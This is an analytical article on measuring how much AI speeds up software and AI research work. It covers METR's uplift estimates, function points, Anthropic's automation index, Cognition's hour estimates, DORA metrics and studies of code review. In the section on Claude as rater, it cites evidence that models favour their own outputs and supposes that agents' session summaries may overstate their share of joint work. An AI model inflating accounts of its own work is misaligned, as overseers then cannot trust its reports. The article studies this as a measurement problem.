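Combining the two models with the verbosity adjustment brings his range down to 1.84 to 2.08, or 1.92 to 2.06 with the corrected weights.

### Code that is cheap to write but barely useful

AI also leads people to write code they would not otherwise have written. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for watching long agent runs, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

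This measurement problem is an old one in the economics of price indices. METR (2026) applies it to AI by distinguishing uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. In Kwa's central case ($a = 0.5$, $g = 8$, $s = 1$), the researcher's old week of work would now take 56% of a week, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.78. Her new week, with eight times the code, would have taken 4.5 weeks without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 4.5. The uplift in value is 2.83. It lies between the other two as long as people divide their time well, because the uplift on old tasks leaves out what she gains by switching to work that AI has sped up, and the uplift on new tasks includes work she would not have done without AI.

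Even a researcher who accurately estimates how long this week's work would have taken by hand will therefore report a speedup near 4.5. This may explain part of the gap between staff estimates and Kwa's figure. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. The respondents were a convenience sample, and many were academics.

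Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick. One of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps that would previously have taken him months. He had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth months of his time. For tasks like this, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor. The 800 fixes that Claude made to Anthropic's API in April 2026 may be a more useful example. The engineer who supervised them estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes had a large effect, but Anthropic lists them among work that would not have happened without Claude, so it had evidently not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

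Kwa replies that his model already allows for some of this, since each additional line adds less value than the one before. An extra discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than they would if they used their time sensibly. He also sets a floor on the value of side-project code. Someone who spends an hour on a side project with AI presumably thinks it is about as well spent as an hour of her main coding. Most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on such projects, so each hour of manual work that AI replaces is worth at least 1/25, or 0.04, of an hour of core coding. This floor is very low, though. If seven of every eight units of code at Anthropic were worth only 0.04 each, the value of the code would have risen 1.28-fold and the uplift would be 1.13.

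### How people use their time, and help with other work

The floor, like the rest of the model, assumes that people divide their time in the way that best serves research. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kwa thinks that part of this result comes from inexperience, which he thinks does not apply at Anthropic, but he accepts that coding has become more fun and that people may do more of it as a result. He expects this distortion to grow as uplift grows.

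Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, address the same problem in companies' spending. They argue that even when a firm chooses its inputs imperfectly, the share it spends on each reflects what it believes that input contributes. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise in code is evidence that Anthropic's staff think more code is worth their time. Judging how far they are right requires other evidence.

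The assumption that AI gives no help outside coding lowers the estimate instead. If AI made the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence of such help. It asked its models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path. An AI judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models could probably have saved some researchers a detour, but the test falls far short of showing a 1.3-fold speedup in all non-coding work.

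### The disagreement at METR

Kwa says at the start of his note that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. His colleague Nate Rush thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but objected to how much Kwa had changed his view based on one metric, arguing that "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush guessed that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the rest might be of very low value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of about 1.6. He was also less sure than Kwa that the mix of people in the count does not matter.

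One commenter on the note suggested that most of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which can be a sensible use of the company's time without advancing its research. Kwa accepts that if the gains are concentrated in jobs other than research, research has sped up by less than his figure. An engineer who uses coding agents wrote that the agents let the team test far more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. The commenter who pointed to products also questioned Kwa's reasoning that the uplift must be large because people would not waste their time. Someone who doubts that code can replace thinking so easily could conclude instead that people are wasting their time.

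Kwa argues that the uplift could be below 2 only if verbosity, barely useful code or badly spent time had very large effects and AI also helped little outside coding. Cunningham, who commented on a draft, is more cautious in his own paper with colleagues. It lists the eightfold figure and the staff surveys as evidence of a clear upward trend whose size is hard to interpret.

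## Rating the size and difficulty of the work

Kwa's estimates depend heavily on what a new line of code is worth, which can't be measured by counting lines. The alternative is to have someone rate how big or difficult each piece of work was. Ratings can cover work that produces no code, and a program need not get a higher rating because its author wrote it at twice the length. But two people can rate the same work differently, and one person can rate it differently a year later.

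### Albrecht's function points

Albrecht worked in a part of IBM that wrote custom business software for outside customers. Its programmers used several languages, and he wanted to know whether their productivity was rising. Lines of code per month would have misled him in the way Jones described. The customers were paying for screens, reports and stored records, so in 1979 Albrecht measured 22 finished projects by counting those.

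His first version had four kinds of item with one weight each. By 1984 IBM had settled on the five kinds and three levels that most counters still use. A counter draws a boundary around the program and lists what crosses it and what the program stores. For a program that a clinic uses to book appointments, the list might include:

- inputs, which bring in data and change what the program stores, such as the form that registers a patient
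- outputs, which send out data after some calculation, such as a monthly report on missed appointments
- inquiries, which only look something up, such as a patient's next appointment
- internal files, which are groups of data that the program maintains, such as its patient records
- external interfaces, which are groups of data that another program maintains and this one reads, such as the hospital's list of doctors.

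The counter then rates each item low, average or high, using tables in the counting manual. An input's rating depends on how many data fields it has and how many files it touches. A form that touches two files is average if it has between 5 and 15 fields and high if it has 16 or more. Each rating has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to the program's size.

| Kind of item | Low | Average | High | In the clinic's program | Points | Points if rated one level higher |
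|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 average | 40 | 60 |
| Outputs | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 average | 25 | 35 |
| Inquiries | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 average | 16 | 24 |
| Internal files | 7 | 10 | 15 | 3 low | 21 | 30 |
| External interfaces | 5 | 7 | 10 | 1 low | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | | | | 107 | 156 |

The last column is 46% higher for the same software. Few counters would misjudge every item in the same direction, but a company's counting habits can bias most items that way, for example if its staff count every button on a form as a separate field.

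In the full IBM method, the counter also scores 14 general characteristics of the program from 0 to 5, such as how many transactions it must handle. Together, these scores set a multiplier from 0.65 to 1.35 for the total, so the clinic's program could end up with 70 to 144 points. The later international standard covers only the unadjusted count.

Function points solve Jones's paradox. Suppose the three teams in his example all wrote the clinic's program, taking 15 months, 7.5 months and, with AI, 5.5 months. The program has 107 points in every version, so the teams delivered about 7, 14 and 19 points per month. By this measure, the AI-assisted team is 1.36 times as productive as the second team, which matches the ratio of their times, and the padding in its code doesn't raise its score.

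### Disagreement between counters

Chris Kemerer tested how closely people agree when they count a system's function points in *Reliability of Function Points Measurement* (1993). He collected more than 100 counts of 27 commercial systems. At each company, two people separately counted the same system by the standard rules, and another two used a variant based on a different way of modelling data. The two counts made by the standard rules differed by a little over 10% on average. Graham Low and Ross Jeffery had found a wider spread, around 30% within one organisation, in *Function Points in the Estimation and Evaluation of the Software Process* (1990).

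A difference of 10% hardly matters when one team works twice as fast as another, but it would hide a yearly improvement of 5% unless the company had many projects and the errors averaged out. Kemerer also found a correlation of up to 0.95 between the two methods, but a high correlation shows only that they rank the systems similarly. If a counter scored every system 46% too high, the scores would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

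In *Function Point Analysis: Difficulties and Improvements* (1988), the British consultant Charles Symons argued that three complexity levels are too coarse, because an input with 100 fields earns only twice the points of an input with one. He also pointed out that merging three linked programs into one removes the interfaces between them and so lowers the count, though the merged program may be harder to build. Albrecht had set the weights by debate and trial inside IBM to reflect what functions were worth to its customers, and Symons saw no reason to expect the same weights to be right elsewhere.

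His replacement, Mark II function points, based its weights on records of how long the work took. In the standard version, each input field is worth 0.58 points, each reference to a stored group of data 1.66 and each output field 0.26. These weights can be checked, unlike Albrecht's, but they become outdated when the work changes. If AI makes input forms ten times faster to build but designing stored data stays as slow as before, a team still using the old weights will appear to gain most by building forms.

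### Shortcuts: lines converted to points, and story points

A trained person can need days to count the function points in a large system, so companies looked for quicker methods. The most common was "backfiring", which divides a program's line count by the average number of lines per function point in its language. Jones published tables of these averages, with about 128 lines per point for C and about 53 for Java. At the Java rate, the clinic's program would take around 5,700 lines.

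Backfiring has the same faults as counting lines, and AI makes them worse. If AI-assisted code is 1.8 times as long, as in METR's trial, backfiring gives the same program 193 function points instead of 107. A company that reports function points should therefore specify whether it counted them directly or converted them from lines of code.

Agile teams, which plan their work in cycles of a week or two, usually size tasks in story points. The team compares each new task with ones it has already done and assigns a number, often from the series 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The team's velocity is the number of points it completes per cycle, which helps it decide how much work to take on next. No manual defines a point, so one team can give 5 points to a task that another team would give 13.

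Ratings inflate when managers treat velocity as a measure of productivity. Suppose a team completes ten tasks per cycle and rates each of them 3. If managers say that 30 points is too few and the team starts rating half of such tasks 5, its velocity rises to 40 with no extra work. This doesn't require cheating, because people are often unsure whether a task is a 3 or a 5 and can choose the 5 when in doubt. Ron Jeffries, a founder of the agile method Extreme Programming, wrote in 2019 that he may have invented story points and was sorry if he had.

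AI can instead push ratings down. A team that sees an agent finish a database migration in an hour will start rating migrations a 2 rather than an 8. If it lowers all its ratings in proportion to the speedup, its velocity stays flat even when its output doubles. A story point measures how hard a task looks to the team at the time, so the team cannot compare its velocity before and after its tools change.

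### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied its R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype, to its own research. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels to rate how much of a piece of work AI did.

| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Marginal: an occasional lookup, some brainstorming or polishing of text |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
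| AL3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, used the scale to rate the more than sixty kinds of task on its list, and called the ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic rates individual items of work that its staff and agents did. It finds them in internal records, including Slack messages, and Claude does most of the rating.

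Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above in August, so at least 64% was at AL3, and that Anthropic placed nothing at AL5. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a chart of the levels since August 2025 and the company's claim that other AI developers could reproduce the method.

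Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish on 5 November promised the company's own analysis of its speed in "the coming weeks", and wrote that AI was speeding up its research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

### Old failures in the new scale

The index has the problem that Kemerer studied, and is more sensitive to it. A function point total includes work at every level, so rating everything one level higher raised the total for the clinic's program by 46%. The index's headline figure counts only work that reaches AL4, so rating everything one level higher would have raised it from 26% to more than 90%, and rating everything one level lower would have reduced it to zero.

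Small differences in where raters draw the line between levels also matter. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to repair an unreliable test, sends the repair back twice with comments, and then merges it. One rater could call that close direction (AL3) and another supervision with corrections (AL4). If a rater moved one in five AL3 items up to AL4, the AL4 share would rise from 26% to about 39%.

Researchers usually check ratings by having two people rate the same items separately, then reporting how often they agree beyond chance. Suppose both raters put 70 of 100 items at AL3 and 30 at AL4, and they agree on 75. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 58. Cohen's kappa, the standard statistic, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, here 17 out of 42, or about 0.4. Most researchers would call this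 moderate at best. Because so much of Anthropic's work is at two neighbouring levels, a raw agreement rate would make the index look more reliable than it is, and the company should publish kappa alongside it.

Disputes over weights recur here. If Claude leads four repairs in a week that would each take a person an hour, and people direct six experiments that take ten hours each, Claude has led 40% of the items but about 6% of the hours. Counting items favours short, well-defined jobs, which are the easiest to hand over. Weighting by the hours people spent would shrink AL4 work almost by definition, since little human time goes into it, and weighting by the hours the work would have taken without AI requires estimating those hours. Nobody has a correct weight, but a company can publish the index under two or three weights and show how much the result changes. Business Today's *Anthropic says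 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the lack of a standard method among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges.

Sampling from internal records adds a further bias. Work that goes through agents leaves requests, logs and summaries, while two researchers who settle the design of an experiment over lunch may leave no record. The sample would then overrepresent AI-led work relative to the thinking around it.

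The scale can also drift, as story points do. In February a "high-level request" might have meant adding a feature to a named file, and by August it might have meant finding out why a training run had slowed down. A rater who expects more of AI each month will understate the rise. The level also depends on how closely people choose to supervise. Engineers who trust Claude more, or have less time to check it, will send fewer corrections, and their work will move from AL3 to AL4 even if Claude's abilities haven't changed.

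### Claude as the rater

The people who counted Albrecht's function points had no stake in a program's size beyond their employer's, and a counter trained in 1985 would use much the same manual in 1990. Claude, by contrast, rates work that Claude did, and Anthropic replaces it with a new version every few months.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people. The better they recognised their own writing, the stronger this preference was. This result may not apply here, because judging who did a task differs from judging how well it was done. But much of the evidence for the rating comes from agents' summaries of their own sessions. If an agent says it completed work that was a joint effort, a model or person who relies on its summary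 will rate the work too high.

Changing the model that does the rating is a separate problem. Anthropic introduced the index in September 2026 with levels going back to August 2025, so it could have used a single version of Claude to rate all those months. In that case, a change of rater cannot explain the rise from under 1% to 26%. The problem starts with later releases, when a new model rates the new months. If that model interprets "leads" a little more broadly, the index will rise on the day of the switch.

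When statistical offices change the basket of goods in a price index, they solve the same problem by measuring one period with both baskets. Anthropic could keep a few hundred items with ratings that people have agreed on, and have each new model rate them before it takes over. If the old model put 26% of a month's work at AL4 and the new one puts 30% of the same month there, the company should publish both figures and re-rate the earlier months. People would have to write the reference ratings, because two Claude models can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

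Outsiders could do some of this checking. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access to internal data similar to what its own risk assessors have, and have them monitor measures such as this one. The value of their checks will depend partly on how much they are allowed to publish. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason would not apply to a kappa or a count of items on which an outside rater disagreed with Claude, since neither reveals how the company trains its models.

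### What ratings are good for

Despite these weaknesses, the index avoids several faults of line counts. If Claude writes 300 lines where 90 would do, the level of the task doesn't change. The scale applies to choosing an experiment or interpreting its results as well as to coding, and a company could break the figure down by kind of task to show where AI still does little. People can also say who did the work without guessing what would have happened without AI.

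The rise from under 1% to 26% is also large. If Anthropic's staff already collaborated with Claude on much of their work in February, a rater that often misclassified AL3 work as AL4 would probably have rated more than 1% of that month's work as AL4. So if the same version of the rater was used for both months, the rise is good evidence that people now hand over much more of the work, even though the true current share could easily be 20% or 40%.

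### Levels and speed

A higher automation level does not mean faster work. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours alone. At AL3 she might finish it with Claude in an hour and a half. At AL4 she might hand it over in the evening, spend half an hour checking it the next morning and merge it sixteen hours after she started. Compared with working alone, she has spent an eighth of the time on the task, but it has taken four times as long to finish. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were slower on the issues where they used AI, though their work on those issues would have been rated at a higher automation level.

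A rough calculation shows that the same published shares are compatible with very different speedups. Suppose the shares are of the time the work used to take, AL4 work now takes people no time, and the 10% below AL3 takes as long as before. The remaining 64% is at AL3, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much faster AL3 work goes. If it goes no faster, the old workload takes 74% of the old time, a speedup of 1.35. If it goes 1.5 times as fast, the speedup is 1.9, and if it goes three times as fast, the speedup is 3.2.

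Forecasters have nevertheless begun to extrapolate the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), quotes the writer Benjamin Todd. Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

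The date depends on the shape of the curve. If the February share was 1%, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% near the end of 2027. A logistic curve through the same two points, the S-shape that often describes how a new technology spreads, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. People probably handed over the easiest work first, which neither curve takes into account. Even if the share at AL4 reached 100%, a person would still supervise every task, so this would fall some way short of the autonomous research that the forecasts concern.

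### Human-equivalent hours

Another way to size a piece of work is to estimate how long a person would have taken to do it. Hours need no invented weights, and companies already pay for work by the hour, so Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) uses them to value the output of Devin, the coding agent that Cognition sells. The company benefits from large estimates, but it describes its method in unusual detail.

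After each Devin session, an AI estimator decides whether the session produced anything useful. If the session opened pull requests, at least one of them must have merged. The estimator then reads the full record of the session and estimates the hours an engineer would have needed for the same output. It follows four rules:

- It imagines the route a person would have taken and ignores the agent's detours and retries.
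- It credits only what the user had not already worked out. A user who supplies a bug report earns Devin the time to diagnose the bug, but a user who supplies a plan earns it only the time to carry out the plan.
- It adds time for learning unfamiliar code if the user's questions show that the user would have needed it.
- It assumes that the engineer already has the right expertise, even if this user does not.

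Cognition tested the estimator against 126 users' guesses of how long 258 of their own sessions would have taken by hand. It used 25 sessions to develop the estimator and the other 233 to evaluate it. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' guesses, and about half were within a factor of two. The number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation in the guesses for the 129 sessions with line data, while the estimator explained 54% on the whole evaluation set.

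Other estimators show the same dependence on context. Cognition reports that METR's estimator reached a correlation of 0.83 on 34 sessions by its own technical staff, a far more uniform group. Anthropic's estimator reached 0.46 on 1,000 open-source tasks, given only a title and a description for each, and human developers reached 0.67 on the same tasks.

The correlation does not show whether the hours are right, for the same reason that Kemerer's 0.95 did not. Cognition's first version ranked the sessions just as well but gave too few hours. To correct this, the company fitted the formula

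$$h = 2.28 \times m^{0.923}$$

where $m$ is the model's estimate and $h$ is the corrected one. If the model estimates two hours, Cognition reports 4.3. The model therefore supplies the relative sizes of the sessions, while the users' guesses set the overall level. If users of a tool tend to overrate the work it saved them, as the developers in METR's trial did, the correction builds their bias into every later estimate. Cognition acknowledges that its evidence is self-reported and that the users it interviewed knew who was asking.

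Errors on single sessions cancel out in a total less than Cognition argues. Cognition treats them as roughly unbiased and independent, but it also found that 58% of the remaining disagreement lay between users. Some people work faster or guess higher than others, and that affects all of their sessions. Suppose ten engineers run 100 sessions each, and their manager wants to know how long the work would have taken this particular team. The 1,000 sessions then carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the typical error in the average is about 25%, compared with 3% if the errors were independent. The problem is much smaller with hundreds of engineers, or when estimating the time an average engineer would take.

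Cognition makes some choices that lower its figure. The users' guesses add up to 1.4 times the total of the corrected estimates, because an estimator that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two will fall short when its estimates are summed. If the estimate is two hours, the true time may be one hour or four, which averages 2.5. Cognition leaves the shortfall in place as a margin of caution. But its hours don't account for bugs that appear after a merge, or for whether the work was worth doing.

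The supervising engineer's estimate of four years for Claude's 800 API fixes is supported by much less evidence. At 2,000 working hours a year, four years is 8,000 hours, or ten hours per fix. That is believable for a single fix in a large and unfamiliar system, but less so for the 500th fix to the same class of error, because people get faster as they repeat a job.

Factories have long used a rule of thumb that each time the number of units made doubles, the next one takes about 20% less time. If the first fix took ten hours and the rest followed that rule, all 800 would take about 1,400 hours, or a little over eight months. The fixes may have been too varied for a person to learn that quickly, and the engineer may already have allowed for learning. But the assumption about learning changes the estimate by a factor of nearly six, and Anthropic could test it by having engineers do a random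 sample of the fixes by hand. Such tests will get harder to run, because each year fewer engineers will have recent experience doing this work without AI.

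## Following the work through to release

Merged code does nothing for users until the company releases it. An estimate of hours saved, such as Cognition's, counts a pull request once it merges, whether the change reaches customers that afternoon or three months later. Measuring how much of a coding gain reaches users requires following the work through to release. The DORA programme has measured this part of software development for more than a decade.

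### The five DORA measures

In their current form, the measures are:

- lead time for changes, the time from committing a change to running it in production
- deployment frequency, or how often the team puts a new version into production
- change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a problem needing immediate repair
- recovery time, or how long the team takes to recover from such a deployment
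- rework rate, the share of deployments that the team had not planned and made only to fix a problem in production.

Suppose a team deploys 40 times in four weeks, or ten times a week. Its median change reaches production 26 hours after the commit. Three of the 40 deployments break something that needs immediate repair, so its change failure rate is 7.5%. The team typically takes 50 minutes to recover. Five of the 40 deployments are unplanned fixes for faults that users had already encountered, so its rework rate is 12.5%.

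DORA groups lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time as throughput, and change failure rate and rework rate as instability. It added rework rate in 2024 because survey answers about change failures had never fitted well with answers about the other measures. Definitions shift as people pass them on. Miroslaw Staron's *The Synthetic Engineer*, which draws on a report about DORA that he had Google's Gemini model write, defines rework rate as the share of working time spent on unplanned fixes. The same team could score 12.5% on one definition and 30% on the other.

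DORA measures lead time from the commit, which makes it an awkward measure of AI's effect. If an agent writes in ten minutes what used to take a person two days, lead time excludes most of the saving, because it comes before the commit, but includes any added wait for review. A team can therefore finish its work sooner while its lead time gets longer.

### Surveys and clusters

A company can calculate all five measures from its own deployment and incident records, but DORA relies mainly on an annual survey. Respondents answer for the main application or service they work on, choosing from broad ranges such as a lead time of "between one day and one week".

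The researchers then run a cluster analysis, in which an algorithm puts respondents with similar answers into the same group. In 2024 it produced four groups:

| Group | Share of respondents | Lead time | Deployments | Change failure rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Under a day | On demand, several a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 22% | A day to a week | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
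| Medium | 35% | A week to a month | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | 25% | One to six months | Monthly to six-monthly | 40% | A week to a month |

DORA became well known for finding that fast teams also tend to be stable, when many managers had assumed that speed reduces stability. The elite and low groups fit this finding, but the two middle groups do not, because the "high" group deploys more often than the "medium" group and has twice its failure rate.

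Critics object that survey respondents guess at their own figures, and that an enthusiast may give flattering answers about both the team's practices and its results. Forsgren, Humble and Kim reply in *Accelerate* that company records also have gaps, that anonymous respondents have little reason to lie, and that their statistical tests found no sign that each respondent's general attitude was driving all of that person's answers. These tests can't rule out honest mistakes that many respondents share.

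The sample is also a problem, because DORA spreads its survey through mailing lists and social media and asks people to pass it on, so it reaches mostly people already interested in such methods. *Accelerate* acknowledges this and says that this was the population it studied. Because the survey observes each team only once, it is also hard to separate the effect of a practice from the habits of the kind of team that adopts it.

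A clustering algorithm will divide almost any data into groups, even where there are no natural gaps, and DORA's groups depend on who answered the survey that year. In 2022 the analysis produced three groups and no elite group. In 2025 DORA replaced the four tiers with seven team profiles that also account for factors such as burnout. It has long advised teams to compare themselves with their own past instead of with other teams.

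The broad answer ranges may be the most serious weakness for measuring a speedup, because a team that cuts its lead time from six days to two gives the same answer both times.

### What DORA found about AI

In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. The same increase was associated with 7.5% better documentation, 3.4% better code quality and 3.1% faster code review. These are changes in scores built from survey answers, so a 7.2% fall in stability doesn't mean 7.2% more failed deployments. The researchers suspected that AI was encouraging people to make bigger changes, which take longer to deliver and are more likely to break something.

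About 90% of the nearly 5,000 respondents to the 2025 survey used AI at work. Higher adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA also examined whether instability still matters when teams deliver faster, and found that it was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. The 2024 estimates are in percentages and the 2025 ones are on a standardised scale, so only their direction can be compared.

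Both results compare people who use AI more with people who use it less at one point in time, after adjusting for other answers. The change in the throughput result could come from better tools, a year of practice or differences in who responded. Because 90% of respondents used AI, the 2025 comparison is mostly between heavy and light users and provides little evidence about working without it.

Other surveys have also found instability. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a New Relic study of American technology companies. Leaders at these companies rated AI-generated code higher at review than code written by their own staff, but they reported more production incidents over the past year. New Relic sells software that monitors programs in production, so it has an interest in this finding, although the pattern matches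 DORA's.

### Amdahl's law and the review queue

A coding tool can leave delivery almost unchanged because coding is only one stage of it. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967. If a stage takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose a change takes ten working days from request to release, and coding takes three of them. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes 0.6 days. The other seven days stay the same, so the whole process takes 7.6 days, which is 1.32 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times faster.

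The formula assumes that the other stages take no longer than before. If review took two of the other seven days and now takes three because there is more code to check, the total is 8.6 days and the speedup falls to 1.16.

Review time can grow much faster than the volume of code because requests wait in a queue. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 pull requests a week and its authors submit 40. Under the simplest queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, each request spends about half a working day in review. If authors submit 45, an eighth more, that time doubles to a whole day, although the reviewers still have spare capacity.

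Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain why human review became a new bottleneck as its staff pushed more code, and why they came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, who said that her team is now slowed by verification, code review and security, and rarely by writing code and tests. She also pointed to the automated systems that build and test each change as another source of delay, so adding human reviewers would relieve only part of the problem.

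The same article reports data from CircleCI, a company that runs such systems, on 28 million automated workflows. Developers were very active in the separate copies of the code where they work, but the flow of changes into the shared codebase was flat or falling.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the gain at each step from writing code to releasing it. They matched GitHub developers who had adopted an AI tool with developers who had been about as active in the same week of the previous year. They used the previous year because many developers use AI without leaving any public trace, and a same-year comparison group would have included some of them. The study followed each pair from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after it.

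The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task independently and submit a pull request. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
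| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer could claim a gain of anywhere from 30% to more than 1,600%, depending on which of these measures they reported. Considered separately, agents that work alongside the developer showed the same pattern, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

The method produces high figures for the early stages because it averages each developer's percentage change, so people who wrote little before adoption count as much as full-time programmers. If one developer goes from one commit a week to three and another goes from 50 to 60, the average gain is 110%, but their combined commits rise by only 24%. The paper finds larger effects among less active developers, so the total volume of code probably rose by less than the averages in the table.

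The release figure comes from a much smaller group than the commit figure, because the researchers had to leave out developers who had no releases in the weeks before adoption and so had no baseline. Among adopters of OpenAI's Codex agent, the commit analysis covers 41,139 developers and the release analysis covers 3,033. The 30% therefore describes people who were already releasing software and excludes anyone whose first release came after AI made it possible.

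App store data covers some of those newcomers. The researchers counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for open-source software. The total rose from mid-2025, very sharply on Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of them, and a larger share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of the extra applications were poor or users take time to discover good ones, and the data don't show which.

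To explain the shrinking gain, the paper models each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort added there. If the earlier stage produces $A$ times as much and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage rises by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + 1 - \theta\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of the earlier stage's output and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula is Amdahl's law, with $\theta$ as the share of time and $A$ as the speedup. The paper estimates $\sigma$ at 0.25, which implies a smaller gain. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $A = 5$, the gain is 1.12, compared with 1.32 under Amdahl's law. The formula probably understates the long-run gain, because it does not let developers move the hours they save on coding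 into review.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

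The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's contribution is lower, at 1.46 times. It compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

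Even the 1.46 figure depends on the method. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time, because usage rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not significant.

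A team can double its pull requests by splitting its work into smaller pieces, so the researchers checked for this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and pull requests for new features rose faster than pull requests overall. People worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These are good reasons to think that the extra code was real work, though they don't measure its value.

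The share of requests that merged drifted down from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this "essentially flat", but the share left unmerged rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. The share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Review also changed so much over the period that a merge no longer meant the same thing.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 1.7 times as many requests as before, roughly matching the growth in reviewers. The number of requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

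Careful human review therefore grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, and the company kept them moving by skipping that review on most of the extra ones. This may have been sensible if the AI reviewers were good enough. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) objects that automating review hands the last human decision about a change to the same kind of system that wrote it. He et al. found no rise in reverts or quick follow-up fixes, but their data doesn't include production incidents. Their study also ends at the merge, so it can't show whether customers received twice as many improvements.

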